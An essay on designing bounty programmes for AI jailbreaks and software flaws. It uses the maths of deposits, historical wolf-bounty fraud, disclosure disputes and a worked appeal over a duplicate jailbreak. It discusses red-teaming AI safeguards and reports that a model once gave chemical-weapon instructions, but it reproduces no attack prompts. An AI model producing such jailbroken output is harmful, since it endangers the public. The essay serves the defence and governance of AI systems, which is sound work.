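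In March, Google complained of a surge of AI-written reports to its bounty for open-source software, which covers projects such as the programming language Go. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, explains that some reports contained hallucinated accounts of how to trigger a flaw, while others described real mistakes in code that an attacker could never reach. Google first responded by demanding stronger proof for some reports and no longer paying for some minor flaws.

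That wasn't enough, and on October 1 Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products because automated submissions had risen sharply and the "vast majority" were invalid. Markovic (2026) adds in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that Google has promised an update in early 2027. Meanwhile, honest researchers can try Google's other bounties or submit a fix through a separate programme that pays for security improvements.

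Invalid reports were common long before language models. *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) cites invalid-report rates of 34.5% for Bugcrowd's public programmes between 2013 and mid-2015, and 54% for HackerOne before it took measures in 2015. Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* reports that one company has paid for 1,343 of 7,091 submissions (19%) since 2017. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) found in Google's own data that most reports did not lead to any bug in a product.

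These figures don't measure how often people invent reports. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025), a study of why programmes reject reports, notes that they turn down reports for being out of scope or having negligible impact, as well as for being wrong. Duplicates can also go unpaid.

### Real flaws in large numbers

A payer who ignored AI-written reports would miss many real flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos models to find flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* describes scanning more than 1,000 open-source projects. Outside security firms checked 1,752 of the findings that the model had rated as serious and confirmed that 1,587 of them (90.6%) were real.

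Anthropic publishes a ledger of these findings, and critics have used it against the company. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. By November 2 Anthropic counted 37,966 findings, of which it had listed 7,349 in the ledger:

| Status in the ledger | Findings | Share of those listed |
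|---|---|---|
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 4,866 | 66% |
| Duplicate | 1,654 | 23% |
| Withdrawn | 419 | 6% |
| Fixed | 217 | 3% |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 | 3% |

Nearly 38,000 findings have led to only 217 fixes so far (0.6%). That is a poor return, but the other findings may still be true, because a real flaw can wait months for a volunteer to repair it. Most duplicates are probably real too. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) itself explains that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first.

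The withdrawn findings are the closest in the table to false claims. They make up 5.7% of the listed findings, which is roughly consistent with Anthropic's stated true positive rate of 94.2%, although Garrity doubts that rate. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's criticism with Anthropic's figures and thought only part of the criticism was justified. The ledger leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft find and quietly fix in their own products.

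The curl project is a better example of how such findings can mislead. In November it received 45 supposed vulnerabilities from Anthropic's scanner. VulnCheck reported after an early count that curl had rejected 19 of the first 34. The final count in daniel.haxx.se's *curl on OSS-Scanner* was five low-severity vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs, three reports that were not bugs, and one report whose advice, if followed, would have created the flaw it warned about.

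Forty-one of the 45 findings therefore identified something real, but only five were vulnerabilities. Nobody was seeking a bounty, but if someone had been, curl would have received far more reports that exaggerated severity than reports that were invented. A penalty for invented claims would have done little to reduce the exaggeration.

### When a false claim pays

A claimant who knows that a report is false will still gain by sending it if the chance of payment is high enough. Let p be the chance that the payer accepts the false claim, R the reward, c the cost of making the claim, and F the penalty if the payer rejects it. The claimant spends c either way, gains R with probability p and loses F with probability 1 − p. On average, the false claim does not pay if

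pR ≤ c + (1 − p)F.

Suppose a company offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak and a false report has a 1% chance of being accepted, so the expected reward for a fake is $500. If a convincing fake takes ten hours of skilled work worth $50 an hour, the cost of faking, c, is also $500 and the company needs no penalty. If a language model writes the fake for $1, the penalty, F, must be at least (500 − 1) / 0.99, or about $504.

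The company could impose this penalty by taking a $504 deposit with each report and keeping it if the report is false. But honest claimants would risk losing their deposits too. If the company wrongly rejects 20% of valid reports, an honest claimant loses an average of 0.2 × $504, or about $101, per report. That error rate is plausible, because an agent hijack that satisfies OpenAI's 50% rule can easily fail a test of ten replays.

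Someone with a real chance of $50,000 would hardly notice $101. But if a valid report of a narrow jailbreak earns only $500 and has a 20% risk of rejection, the claimant can expect $400, and the deposit takes away a quarter of that.

The deposit depends heavily on how well the company checks reports:

| Reward | Chance that a false claim gets paid | Deposit needed | Average loss for an honest claimant |
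|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 0.1% | $49 | $10 |
| $50,000 | 1% | $504 | $101 |
| $50,000 | 5% | $2,631 | $526 |
| $5,000 | 0.1% | $4 | $0.80 |
| $5,000 | 1% | $49 | $10 |
| $5,000 | 5% | $262 | $52 |

The table assumes that a fake costs $1 and that the company wrongly rejects 20% of valid reports. A company that cuts the share of fakes it pays from 1% to 0.1% can reduce the deposit for a $50,000 reward from $504 to $49. It should cut that share by checking more accurately, since simply being stricter would also reject more honest claimants.

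The relevant p is the claimant's own estimate. Someone who trusts a chatbot may think a worthless report has a 50% chance of winning $50,000, and deterring them would take a deposit of almost $50,000. Losing a smaller deposit might still teach them to check the next report.

Curl set R to zero. Even an easily invented claim then earns no money, but neither does a true one. This may suit a project that many people would help for the credit alone. It is harder to recommend for biology jailbreaks, where OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement stops people from publicizing what they find.

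### Oaths and fines

Wolf bounties relied on oaths from early on. Under a 1795 law of the Northwest Territory, a claimant had to swear who had killed the animal and that it had died in an inhabited part of the county. Waller and Errington observed that claimants in Iowa most often evaded the requirements for which an oath was the only proof, despite the penalties.

An oath stops people who would bend the truth but are afraid to swear to a lie, perhaps because the justice knows their neighbours. It also turns away a scrupulous hunter who cannot remember whether the wolf died nine or eleven days ago.

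For AI reports, a general promise that everything is true achieves little, because someone fooled by a chatbot will sign it sincerely. A specific statement should work better, such as "I ran this prompt myself, from this account, on this date." Someone who has only forwarded a chatbot's answer will know that the statement is false, and the company can check it against the logs. This requirement would exclude people who report jailbreaks they saw on a forum, so a company that wants those reports should provide a separate form for them.

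In 1892, Iowa added a fine of $50 to $100 for presenting a false claim, when the bounty for an adult wolf was $5. If every rejected claim had led to the minimum fine and the false token had cost nothing, cheating would have paid on average only for someone with more than a 91% chance of success (50 / 55).

But an auditor who suspected a dog's pelt could refuse to pay, which was much less trouble than going to court. If one rejected claim in twenty led to a fine, the average penalty per rejected claim would have been $2.50, and cheating would have been profitable with any chance of success above 33%. Once the legislature raised the bounty to $20 in 1913, an 11% chance would have been enough.

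The same fine was still in force in 1961. By then someone could bring in fifty foxes from Missouri and claim $100, which equaled the maximum fine if the court treated the batch as a single false claim. A fine set as a multiple of the sum claimed would have risen with both the bounty and the number of animals.

Fines deter people who live nearby and have something to lose. They may also deter an honest hunter with an odd-looking coyote that an auditor could mistake for a dog. An AI company is unlikely to collect a $100 fine from a stranger in another country, which is the main argument for taking a deposit in advance.

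### Working proof

Requiring working proof directly affects p. Under stricter rules introduced in March, Google required some reports to include either a demonstration through OSS-Fuzz, its automated testing service for open-source programs, or a fix that the software's maintainers had already accepted. CSO Online's headline, *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026), is misleading because the rule concerned the quality of the proof and did not forbid the use of AI.

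Requiring a demonstration stops claimants who have only a plausible story. It also turns away people who have spotted a real flaw but lack the skill to trigger it, though there are fewer of them than before. Stenberg says AI now often produces good demonstrations, which once took a researcher a lot of work. But a demonstration may show only that a bug exists, and someone still has to decide whether it endangers anyone.

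Proof requirements also save little time if people ignore them and an engineer has to read the report to find out. An AI company has an advantage here because its submission form can run the claimant's prompt. If the prompt gets only refusals in, say, twenty tries, the form can show the claimant the results and ask for more evidence. A false report then uses a little computing time but no engineer's time. On its own, this test would turn away jailbreaks that rarely succeed or that need a long conversation, so the form should let claimants specify the steps and point to an earlier success in their logs.

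Where a replay would be slow, checkers can first look for obvious signs of invention. Chromium's *Shepherding AI Reports*, a guide for engineers who handle reports about Google's Chrome browser, recommends looking for bogus references, such as a false comparison with an earlier flaw. Checking a reference takes a minute. The guide warns that such signs are not conclusive. An honest claimant may well have let a chatbot add a wrong reference to a correct report.

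### Deposits

The idea of charging claimants is older than the present surge. According to Laszka and colleagues, the computer scientist Stuart Schechter proposed in 2002 that people who report flaws pay the cost of processing their reports. Laszka and colleagues thought that the charge would keep many people from reporting anything, and that this was why nobody had put the idea into practice.

In January 2026, Stenberg considered charging a fee to submit reports to curl. He decided against it because taking payments from many countries is complicated, people would dispute charges, and the fee would deter some people who had found real flaws. He did not rule out introducing one later.

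A refundable deposit is fairer than a fee. Claimants can't avoid it by opening more accounts, as they can with most other deterrents, because they pay it for each report. It stops people who send hundreds of reports in the hope that one will get through. Among honest claimants, it is hardest on students, people in poor countries and anyone whose bank makes foreign payments difficult. A deposit of $504 may be more than some of them earn in a month.

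The risk of losing money also discourages honest people who are unsure. Suppose a valid report earns the researcher $1,000 and an invalid one costs them $504. Sending a report is then worthwhile only if the researcher thinks it has at least a 34% chance of being valid (504 / 1,504). A company that can replay a prompt in a few minutes would probably want to see some of the reports below that threshold.

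The company can avoid most of this harm by withholding the deposit only when a report describes something that never happened. It should return deposits for duplicates, since claimants can't see what others have filed, and for jailbreaks that worked according to the logs but failed on replay. It should give forfeited deposits to charity, because otherwise it would make money by rejecting reports.

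### Reputation scores and submission limits

Laszka and colleagues built a mathematical model of why claimants send reports they have not checked. Suppose someone finds 100 possible flaws, of which 20 are real. They collect 20 bounties whether they send all 100 or check first and send only the real ones. Checking takes time and earns them nothing, so in the model they don't do it unless the payer gives them a reason.

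One possible reason to check is a minimum accuracy requirement. If at least half of a claimant's reports must be valid, this claimant has to check 75 of the 100 possible flaws. On average, 15 of those 75 are real and 60 are not. The claimant drops the 60 and sends the other 40, including the 25 unchecked ones, and 20 of those 40 are real.

Laszka and colleagues compared this minimum-accuracy rule with a limit on the number of reports and with a deduction from the claimant's earnings for each invalid report. They used two types of claimant, one much better at checking than the other. With each rule at its best setting, minimum accuracy raised the payer's net benefit by 31%, a limit on reports by 13% and deductions by 52%. Deductions did best because each claimant could check as much as was worthwhile for them instead of meeting a common standard.

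The percentages depend on formulas that the researchers chose, so the ranking is more useful than the numbers. If the bounty was too low, none of the rules helped, and deductions could drive people away. The model also leaves out claimants who abandon an account once it has a bad record. A payer cannot deduct anything from a person who has never earned a bounty, but a deposit works from the first report.

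After HackerOne let its customers set a minimum accuracy and limit submissions, the share of invalid reports fell from 54% to about 25%, by its own figures. It offered both measures together, so the drop doesn't show which one mattered.

A reputation score stops people who keep sending junk under one name. But it also turns away newcomers, and with jailbreaks a newcomer may be the person a company needs, such as a virologist who has never reported a flaw but can tell that a model's answer is dangerous. A company could let each newcomer file a few reports before the score applies, although this would also let a cheat file a few invented reports from every new account.

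*Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) suggests a quicker way for claimants to earn trust. The payer plants a flaw and gives priority to other reports from people who report it. An AI company could plant a harmless weakness in a test version of its model, such as an unusual way of asking that gets the model to give a recipe it otherwise refuses. Finding the weakness would show that the claimant had used the model. The company would have to change it often, because people would share it. The method would also overlook a skilled researcher who found a real weakness but not the planted one.

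A submission limit mainly stops people who send reports in bulk from one account. In the model of Laszka and colleagues, a limit that is too strict leaves the payer worse off than having no rule, because people look for fewer flaws. A limit of two reports a week also gives a researcher with ten good jailbreaks a reason to hold some back for a month. The company could raise the limit after each valid report, so that a prolific honest claimant would face only a short delay.

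### Invitations and bans

OpenAI already uses the strictest entry rule for jailbreaks by requiring researchers to apply to join its private campaigns. This keeps out nearly everyone who would submit a report that a chatbot made up, and the company knows who it has admitted. It also keeps out talented people who lack a track record or contacts. Anthropic invited only about half of those who applied to its first private programme, and nobody knows what the others would have found.

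A ban stops a known offender and may worry people who report under their real names, but someone with a throwaway account can come back the same day. Curl's policy is to ban and publicly ridicule people who send in AI slop, and Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reports that other projects also ban people for bad AI-generated reports.

Ridicule probably deters more honest beginners than cheats, since a cheat can hide behind a false name. A ban on AI-written reports would be worse. Stenberg says that all of the hundreds of reports curl received in recent months involved AI to some extent, so such a ban would also have excluded every report of a real vulnerability. It seems better to ban people for making false claims than for using AI. A project might warn someone after one false report and ban them after a second, but immediately ban anyone who has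 clearly forged a transcript.

### What jailbreak programmes have published

No AI company appears to have published the rate of invalid reports in a jailbreak programme. OpenAI's announcements do not give one. The closest available evidence is from Anthropic's first private programme, in which no report earned the full reward. But many of those reports earned partial payments for real answers, so this result shows almost nothing about how many reports were invented.

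Without such data, a company designing a bounty has to guess p, and the table of deposits shows how much the deposit depends on that guess. The company could measure p by adding invented reports to the queue and counting how many its checkers approve. If they approved three out of 300, the best estimate would be 1%, with a plausible range from about 0.2% to 3%. For a $50,000 reward, the deposit could then be anywhere from about $100 to $1,500.

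## Who judges the claims and how disputes are settled

A company can measure how often its checkers approve false claims by adding invented reports to the queue, but it also needs to know how often they reject true ones. Checkers may have their own reasons to favor approving or rejecting claims. The officials who certified wolves often knew the claimant, and an AI company is usually judging its own safeguards.

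### Neighbours, taxpayers and fees

Colonial legislators favoured uniform bounties for a whole colony, but local taxpayers cared just as much about cost and fraud. Iowans later had much the same disagreement. *Government Bounties*, an article in the history magazine *The Palimpsest*, quotes a prominent sheep breeder who wanted a state bounty of $20 on old wolves when the rate was $1. Counties had to pay the bounties, and some couldn't. Mahaska County paid only fifty cents a scalp, but by July 1845 its treasury was so low that the commissioners stopped paying for wolves.

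According to Waller and Errington, Iowa's law of 1840 gave a justice of the peace 12½ cents for witnessing a claim, half the lowest bounty for a young wolf. A hunter could presumably choose among several justices, so a strict one would have earned less. In 1858 legislators banned the fee and allowed county judges to certify claims too. County auditors replaced the judges in 1872. From 1892 only the auditor could accept a wolf, so hunters could no longer choose who judged their claims within a county, and one person saw them all.

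Waller and Errington explain that officials sometimes paid on doubtful proof because each fraud seemed small. That makes sense for a single fox, but claimants soon learn which officials don't challenge doubtful claims.

The Minnesota Legislature's *An act to provide a bounty for killing wolves* (1903) still required the claimant to pay the town clerk 25 cents for a certificate and ten cents for filing it. The clerk earned nothing if he decided that the animal was a dog. The county auditor had to examine the hide again, which was a useful check, but the state reimbursed the county for the bounty, so the county lost little by approving a false claim. In a county with 2% of the state's taxable property, a false $7.50 bounty would cost local taxpayers 15 cents and bring $7.50 into the neighbourhood.

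Taxpayers further away had more reason to object. Nebraskaland (2018) describes eastern Nebraskans who did not want to pay for what they saw as a western problem. In 1902 Nebraska's state auditor investigated the large number of claims. History Nebraska reprints a newspaper report that the auditor concluded western farmers were breeding wolves and coyotes for the bounty, including one who had raised more than 100 wolves in a summer. The auditor was hardly neutral, having wanted to save the state money, but county clerks had less reason to investigate. The auditor who may have stopped the payments for heads in Washington Territory would have had a similar incentive.

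Some officials joined in the fraud. In Sheridan County, Kansas, the clerk J. B. McPherson was supposed to destroy scalps after the county paid for them. Instead he let people take them and collect the bounty again, and he kept a share. He said he had been trying to expose the others. The Supreme Court of Kansas called this explanation "a lame apology" and upheld his removal in *McPherson v. State* (1898). *The Bounty Scandal*, a Utah newspaper article, reports accusations of conspiracy against junior officials who issued certificates in several counties.

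The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *An Act Providing a Bounty on Certain Stock-Destroying Animals* (1897) made this kind of fraud harder. The auditor had to examine each skin together with the county treasurer or a court clerk, so a crooked auditor now needed a second official's help. The auditor also had to record each skin in a bound book and could not charge a fee. An official who signed a certificate without counting the skins risked a $500 fine or three months in jail. Two local taxpayers also had to state that they knew the claimant and believed the animal had died in the county. This last check was weak, because the taxpayers were probably the claimant's friends and the state paid the bounty.

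Even honest auditors could miss a pattern that crossed county lines. In 1897 a group who said they were wolf hunters camped by a river in Warren County, Iowa. Auditors from several other counties gave evidence about the group at a trial that the Supreme Court of Iowa later reviewed. Each had seen only part of what the group was doing. One recalled that the hides looked old and were smaller and darker than usual.

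### Hunters who sued

Counties also refused to pay claims that an official had certified, and some claimants went to court. In June 1885 David Walch swore that he had caught ten grown wolves in one Jones County township that month. A justice certified the claim on June 18 and destroyed the scalps. The county board refused to pay, arguing that the papers did not prove where the wolves had died or that the scalps had ears.

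In *Murray v. Jones County* (1887), the Supreme Court of Iowa ruled against the county. The court reasoned that if the legislators had wanted anyone to review the justice's decision, they would have told him to keep the scalps. Destroying a scalp prevented a second claim on it, but also made the first decision final. The board may have had good reason to doubt a claim for ten wolves in eighteen days, but it had no scalps left to examine.

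In 1892 Iowa's legislature let county boards demand further evidence for bounty claims. The Iowa Supreme Court held in *Bourrett v. Palo Alto County* (1898) that a board could use this power to find out whether a claim was true. If nobody disputed the facts, the board had to pay, and the hunter could sue if it didn't. This seems a good rule for any bounty, since the payer can check a claim but cannot refuse a valid one simply to save money.

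Claimants who won in court did not always get the whole bounty. Louis Enstrom killed a wolf in February 1916 and sued the auditor of Roseau County, Minnesota, for $7.50 from the state and $2.50 from the county. The legislature had set aside no money for wolf bounties since 1913. In *State ex rel. Enstrom v. Bertilrud* (1918), the Minnesota Supreme Court awarded him the county's $2.50 and told him to wait for the state's $7.50.

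### The rules of 264 AI companies

The company that receives a jailbreak report decides whether its own safeguards failed, and pays if it finds that they did. The person who reports the jailbreak has no equivalent of the justice's certificate.

Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied 264 companies from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm. They searched company websites, bounty platforms and search engines for each company's rules on reporting flaws. They found no way to report a flaw to 96 of the companies (36%). About 40% offered rewards, and only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws.

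The researchers then counted how often the rules accepted or excluded each kind of AI problem:

| Problem | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a company's model | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (planted instructions) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Only three of the 264 companies, about 1%, explicitly accepted jailbreaks. But companies do not always refuse reports of flaws that their rules leave out. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has fixed AI flaws that its rules do not mention. Piao and colleagues also could not see the scope of private programmes, and their data end in August 2025. They studied what companies promised to accept, so a company that accepted jailbreaks in its rules but rejected every report would still count among the three.

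Companies were most willing to accept problems with a clear result, such as one customer reading another's data. Eight companies excluded certain AI problems because they saw no demonstrable impact, seven because the model was behaving as expected, and five because the problem could not be reliably reproduced. Google excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to fix completely. OpenAI argued that problems with a model's behaviour are not separate flaws that engineers can fix directly.

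Google's first reason holds for rude jokes, but when someone gets instructions for a weapon, the likely victims are other people. Its second reason is true of most safeguards, and a partial repair is still useful, as Anthropic's new classifier after the Amazon report suggests. The better argument for a narrow scope is that a company with few qualified checkers may judge a short list of problems more reliably than a long one.

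### Six rewards at OpenAI

OpenAI's safety and security teams sort the reports to its public safety bounty, which excludes jailbreaks. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* cites the programme's public page, which in 2026 showed six rewarded reports and an average payment of $250 over the last three months. The minimum payment was also $250. If the average and the minimum are both exact, every reward in those three months was the minimum.

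These seem to be the latest public figures. A few days after the launch in March, DIGIT had reported two rewards, averaging $500. The Forum post dates the programme to July 2025, but OpenAI announced it on March 25, 2026. The post also describes the GPT-5.5 biology bounty, which closed in July 2026, as still open, so the six rewards came in at most four months, which is less striking than six in a year.

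The author thinks the most likely explanation for there being only six rewards is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust. Alternatively, too few people may know about the programme, or OpenAI may be defining valid reports narrowly to save money. The public figures don't show which explanation is right, because the six rewards could have come from ten reports or from 6,000. The small payments are only weak evidence of stinginess, since modest rewards are normal at OpenAI. DIGIT reported an average of about $591 for its ordinary security bounty.

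### Disputes over severity and repairs

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe the process from the claimant's side. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers. The two write that companies listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute their severity, decide alone when to make repairs, and do not guarantee that they will act.

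Barton-Cooper had less success reporting as an individual. In October 2025 he emailed the company now known as SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that its model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

Both writers find jailbreaks themselves, and the article does not give the companies' side of the severity disputes, so readers cannot tell who was right. The unanswered email is stronger evidence, because acknowledging a report requires no technical judgement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may fear creating a record of known risks that could help someone sue them.

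They also object to the secrecy agreements, which they think now protect companies' reputations more than the public. They accept that publishing a jailbreak before it is repaired could help criminals. Anthropic's biology programme, however, forbids participants to reveal even repaired jailbreaks without its consent. The same prompt may still work on another company's model after the repair, which justifies hiding the prompt, but not the fact that somebody found a jailbreak or how long the repair took.

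Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking is much more open, but it pays nothing. Anyone can report a jailbreak without signing an agreement, and can also tell other affected companies. They can publish once they have agreed a date with Anthropic. A similar programme for biology would need tighter limits on publication, because instructions for making a virus stay dangerous after the company has fixed the model.

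### Explaining and counting decisions

Claimants would have fewer disputes with a company that published detailed acceptance criteria. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want rubrics clear enough for an outside expert to apply. But a detailed rubric for a biology question would give away part of the answer. The company could instead publish the pass mark and a complete rubric for a harmless question, then have an outside expert confirm that the secret rubrics are equally strict.

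Giving reasons for a rejection can also be dangerous. If a checker tells a claimant that the fourth step of an answer is wrong, the claimant learns that the other steps are probably right. Someone who kept submitting corrected versions could use the checker's feedback to learn the right answer. It is safer to say which test the report failed and by how much, such as "worked in two of ten replays" or "below the pass mark on question three". An honest claimant can still use this information to challenge the decision.

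Each quarter a company could easily publish the number of reports it received, paid for and rejected for each reason, and the number of decisions it reversed on appeal. It should hold back figures about jailbreaks it has not repaired, since criminals could learn from them that there was something to find. The Forum post also proposes publishing examples of accepted and rejected reports with the amounts paid. This is easy for reports about hijacked calendars but would take careful editing for reports about pathogens.

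### Outside triage and appeals

A company can hire a bounty platform to triage reports. The platform has less to lose than the company from admitting that a safeguard failed, but the company is still its customer. The platform should earn the same fee whether it accepts or rejects a report, unlike the Minnesota town clerk. Outside triage also exposes the evidence to more people, so it suits attacks on agents better than biology jailbreaks, which few people are qualified to judge and even fewer should read.

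Platforms already handle some appeals. HackerOne accepts requests for mediation about the size of a bounty, a duplicate ruling or a company's failure to reply. Its mediators can ask the company for its side and recommend that it reconsider. Immunefi, which handles bounties for cryptocurrency projects, also mediates disputes over payment. GitLab's support staff have a reply template for unhappy researchers, *Redirecting bug bounty / vulnerability report disputes to HackerOne (reply template)*, which says that support cannot review a decision and sends them back to the original report or to HackerOne.

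HackerOne once told TechTarget that researchers had won 74% of valid mediation requests, which suggests that companies' first decisions are wrong often enough to make appeals worthwhile. The figure is not an error rate for all decisions, because researchers mostly appeal when they have a good case and HackerOne decides which requests are valid.

Duplicate rulings are especially hard to appeal. Rao's *My finding was marked Duplicate and I disagree* explains that the security platform Cantina reopens a decision only if the researcher provides new proof, such as a different root cause. Cantina does not reveal the original report, so the researcher has to prove the difference without reading it. HackenProof splits a contest reward among everyone who reports the same flaw, according to its *Judging / Triaging*. This makes a duplicate ruling matter less but encourages people to enter under several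 names.

An arbiter who can read both reports would solve the problem. For dangerous material, the company could keep the reports and give the arbiter only their hashes on the day they arrive. If there is a dispute, the arbiter reads the files on the company's premises and uses the hashes to confirm that nobody has changed them. This creates no extra copies, but the company could still lose a file, in which case the arbiter should rule against it.

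Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let company leaders overrule an outside expert only if they signed the decision and counted it in published statistics. Eventually they want an independent clearinghouse to receive and grade jailbreaks for all the companies. They compare it to CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. The clearinghouse could notice a claimant who was misleading several companies, as the Iowa auditors did when they compared notes. It would also hold working jailbreaks for many models, so a thief could get them by breaking into one place.

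### Re-checking old decisions

Most claimants never appeal, so a company should also have someone re-check a random sample of its decisions. Suppose it pays 40 reports in a year and refuses 960. A reviewer examines 60 of the refusals and finds three mistakes. The best estimate is that 5% of all the refusals, or 48 reports, were mistakes, although the true number could plausibly be from about 10 to 130.

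The reviewer should check payments as well. If four of the 40 were mistakes, a random check of 20 would find at least one about 95% of the time. If reviewers looked only at payments, checkers would soon learn that refusing claims was safer.

Re-checks alone do little to deter a company from deliberately refusing valid claims. If each wrongful refusal saves $5,000 and a reviewer examines one refusal in sixteen, the company would have to lose an extra $75,000 each time it was caught to make refusing unprofitable. If appeals raised the chance of discovery to one half, an extra $5,000 would be enough.

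Re-checks give the company another reason to keep refused reports and old versions of the model. To limit exposure to dangerous text, the reviewer could start with the original replay results and the grader's scores, and read the model's answers only if those don't settle the dispute.

### A disputed duplicate

Suppose a company pays $25,000 for a universal jailbreak and smaller sums for narrow ones. On March 3 Oskar submits a prompt that gets three of the five test questions answered, and the company pays him $2,000. On March 28 the company makes a fix that stops the prompt from working.

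On April 14 Wen reports a prompt that gets the model to answer all five questions. It works in eight of ten replays. The engineers build a new repair, and when they try it on the February version, it stops Oskar's prompt too. The checker rules that Wen's report is a duplicate and pays her nothing. She asks why, and learns only that someone had already reported the same weakness. On April 30 she appeals to an outside arbiter.

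The arbiter needs these records:

| Record | Who has it | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| The rules in force on April 14 | Both | What counts as a duplicate |
| Wen's report and its hash | Both | What she reported, and when |
| Wen's notes and failed attempts | Wen; partly in the company's logs | Whether she developed the prompt herself |
| Oskar's report and its time of arrival | Company | What the company already knew |
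| A list of everyone who opened Oskar's report | Company | Whether someone could have leaked it |
| Replay results for both prompts | Company | Which questions each one unlocks |
| Copies of the model before and after each repair | Company | Whether the prompts share a weakness |

Wen can supply very little of this, so she would probably lose if she had to prove her case alone.

The arbiter first rules out copying. Wen's logs show two weeks of failed attempts, and nobody connected with her opened Oskar's report. The arbiter then runs both prompts on the model with only the March repair. Oskar's fails all 20 times, while Wen's works 16 times. The company had told Wen it already knew about the weakness she reported, but its repair for the earlier report did not stop her prompt from working.

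The March repair may just have been too narrow, so the arbiter also tests the April repair on 20 unrelated old jailbreaks. The April repair stops Oskar's prompt but only one of the 20, so Oskar probably found a special case of the weakness that Wen reported in full.

The arbiter awards Wen $23,000, which is the reward for a universal jailbreak minus the $2,000 that Oskar keeps. In the written decision, the arbiter tells her that an earlier report covered three of the questions and that the fix for that report did not stop her prompt. The decision does not quote Oskar's prompt or any of the model's answers.

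If the arbiter's work costs $3,000, it is worth paying for when the dispute is over $23,000 but not when it is over $250. For small claims, the company could ask an employee who took no part in the first decision to run the same tests, and include some of those cases in the random re-checks.
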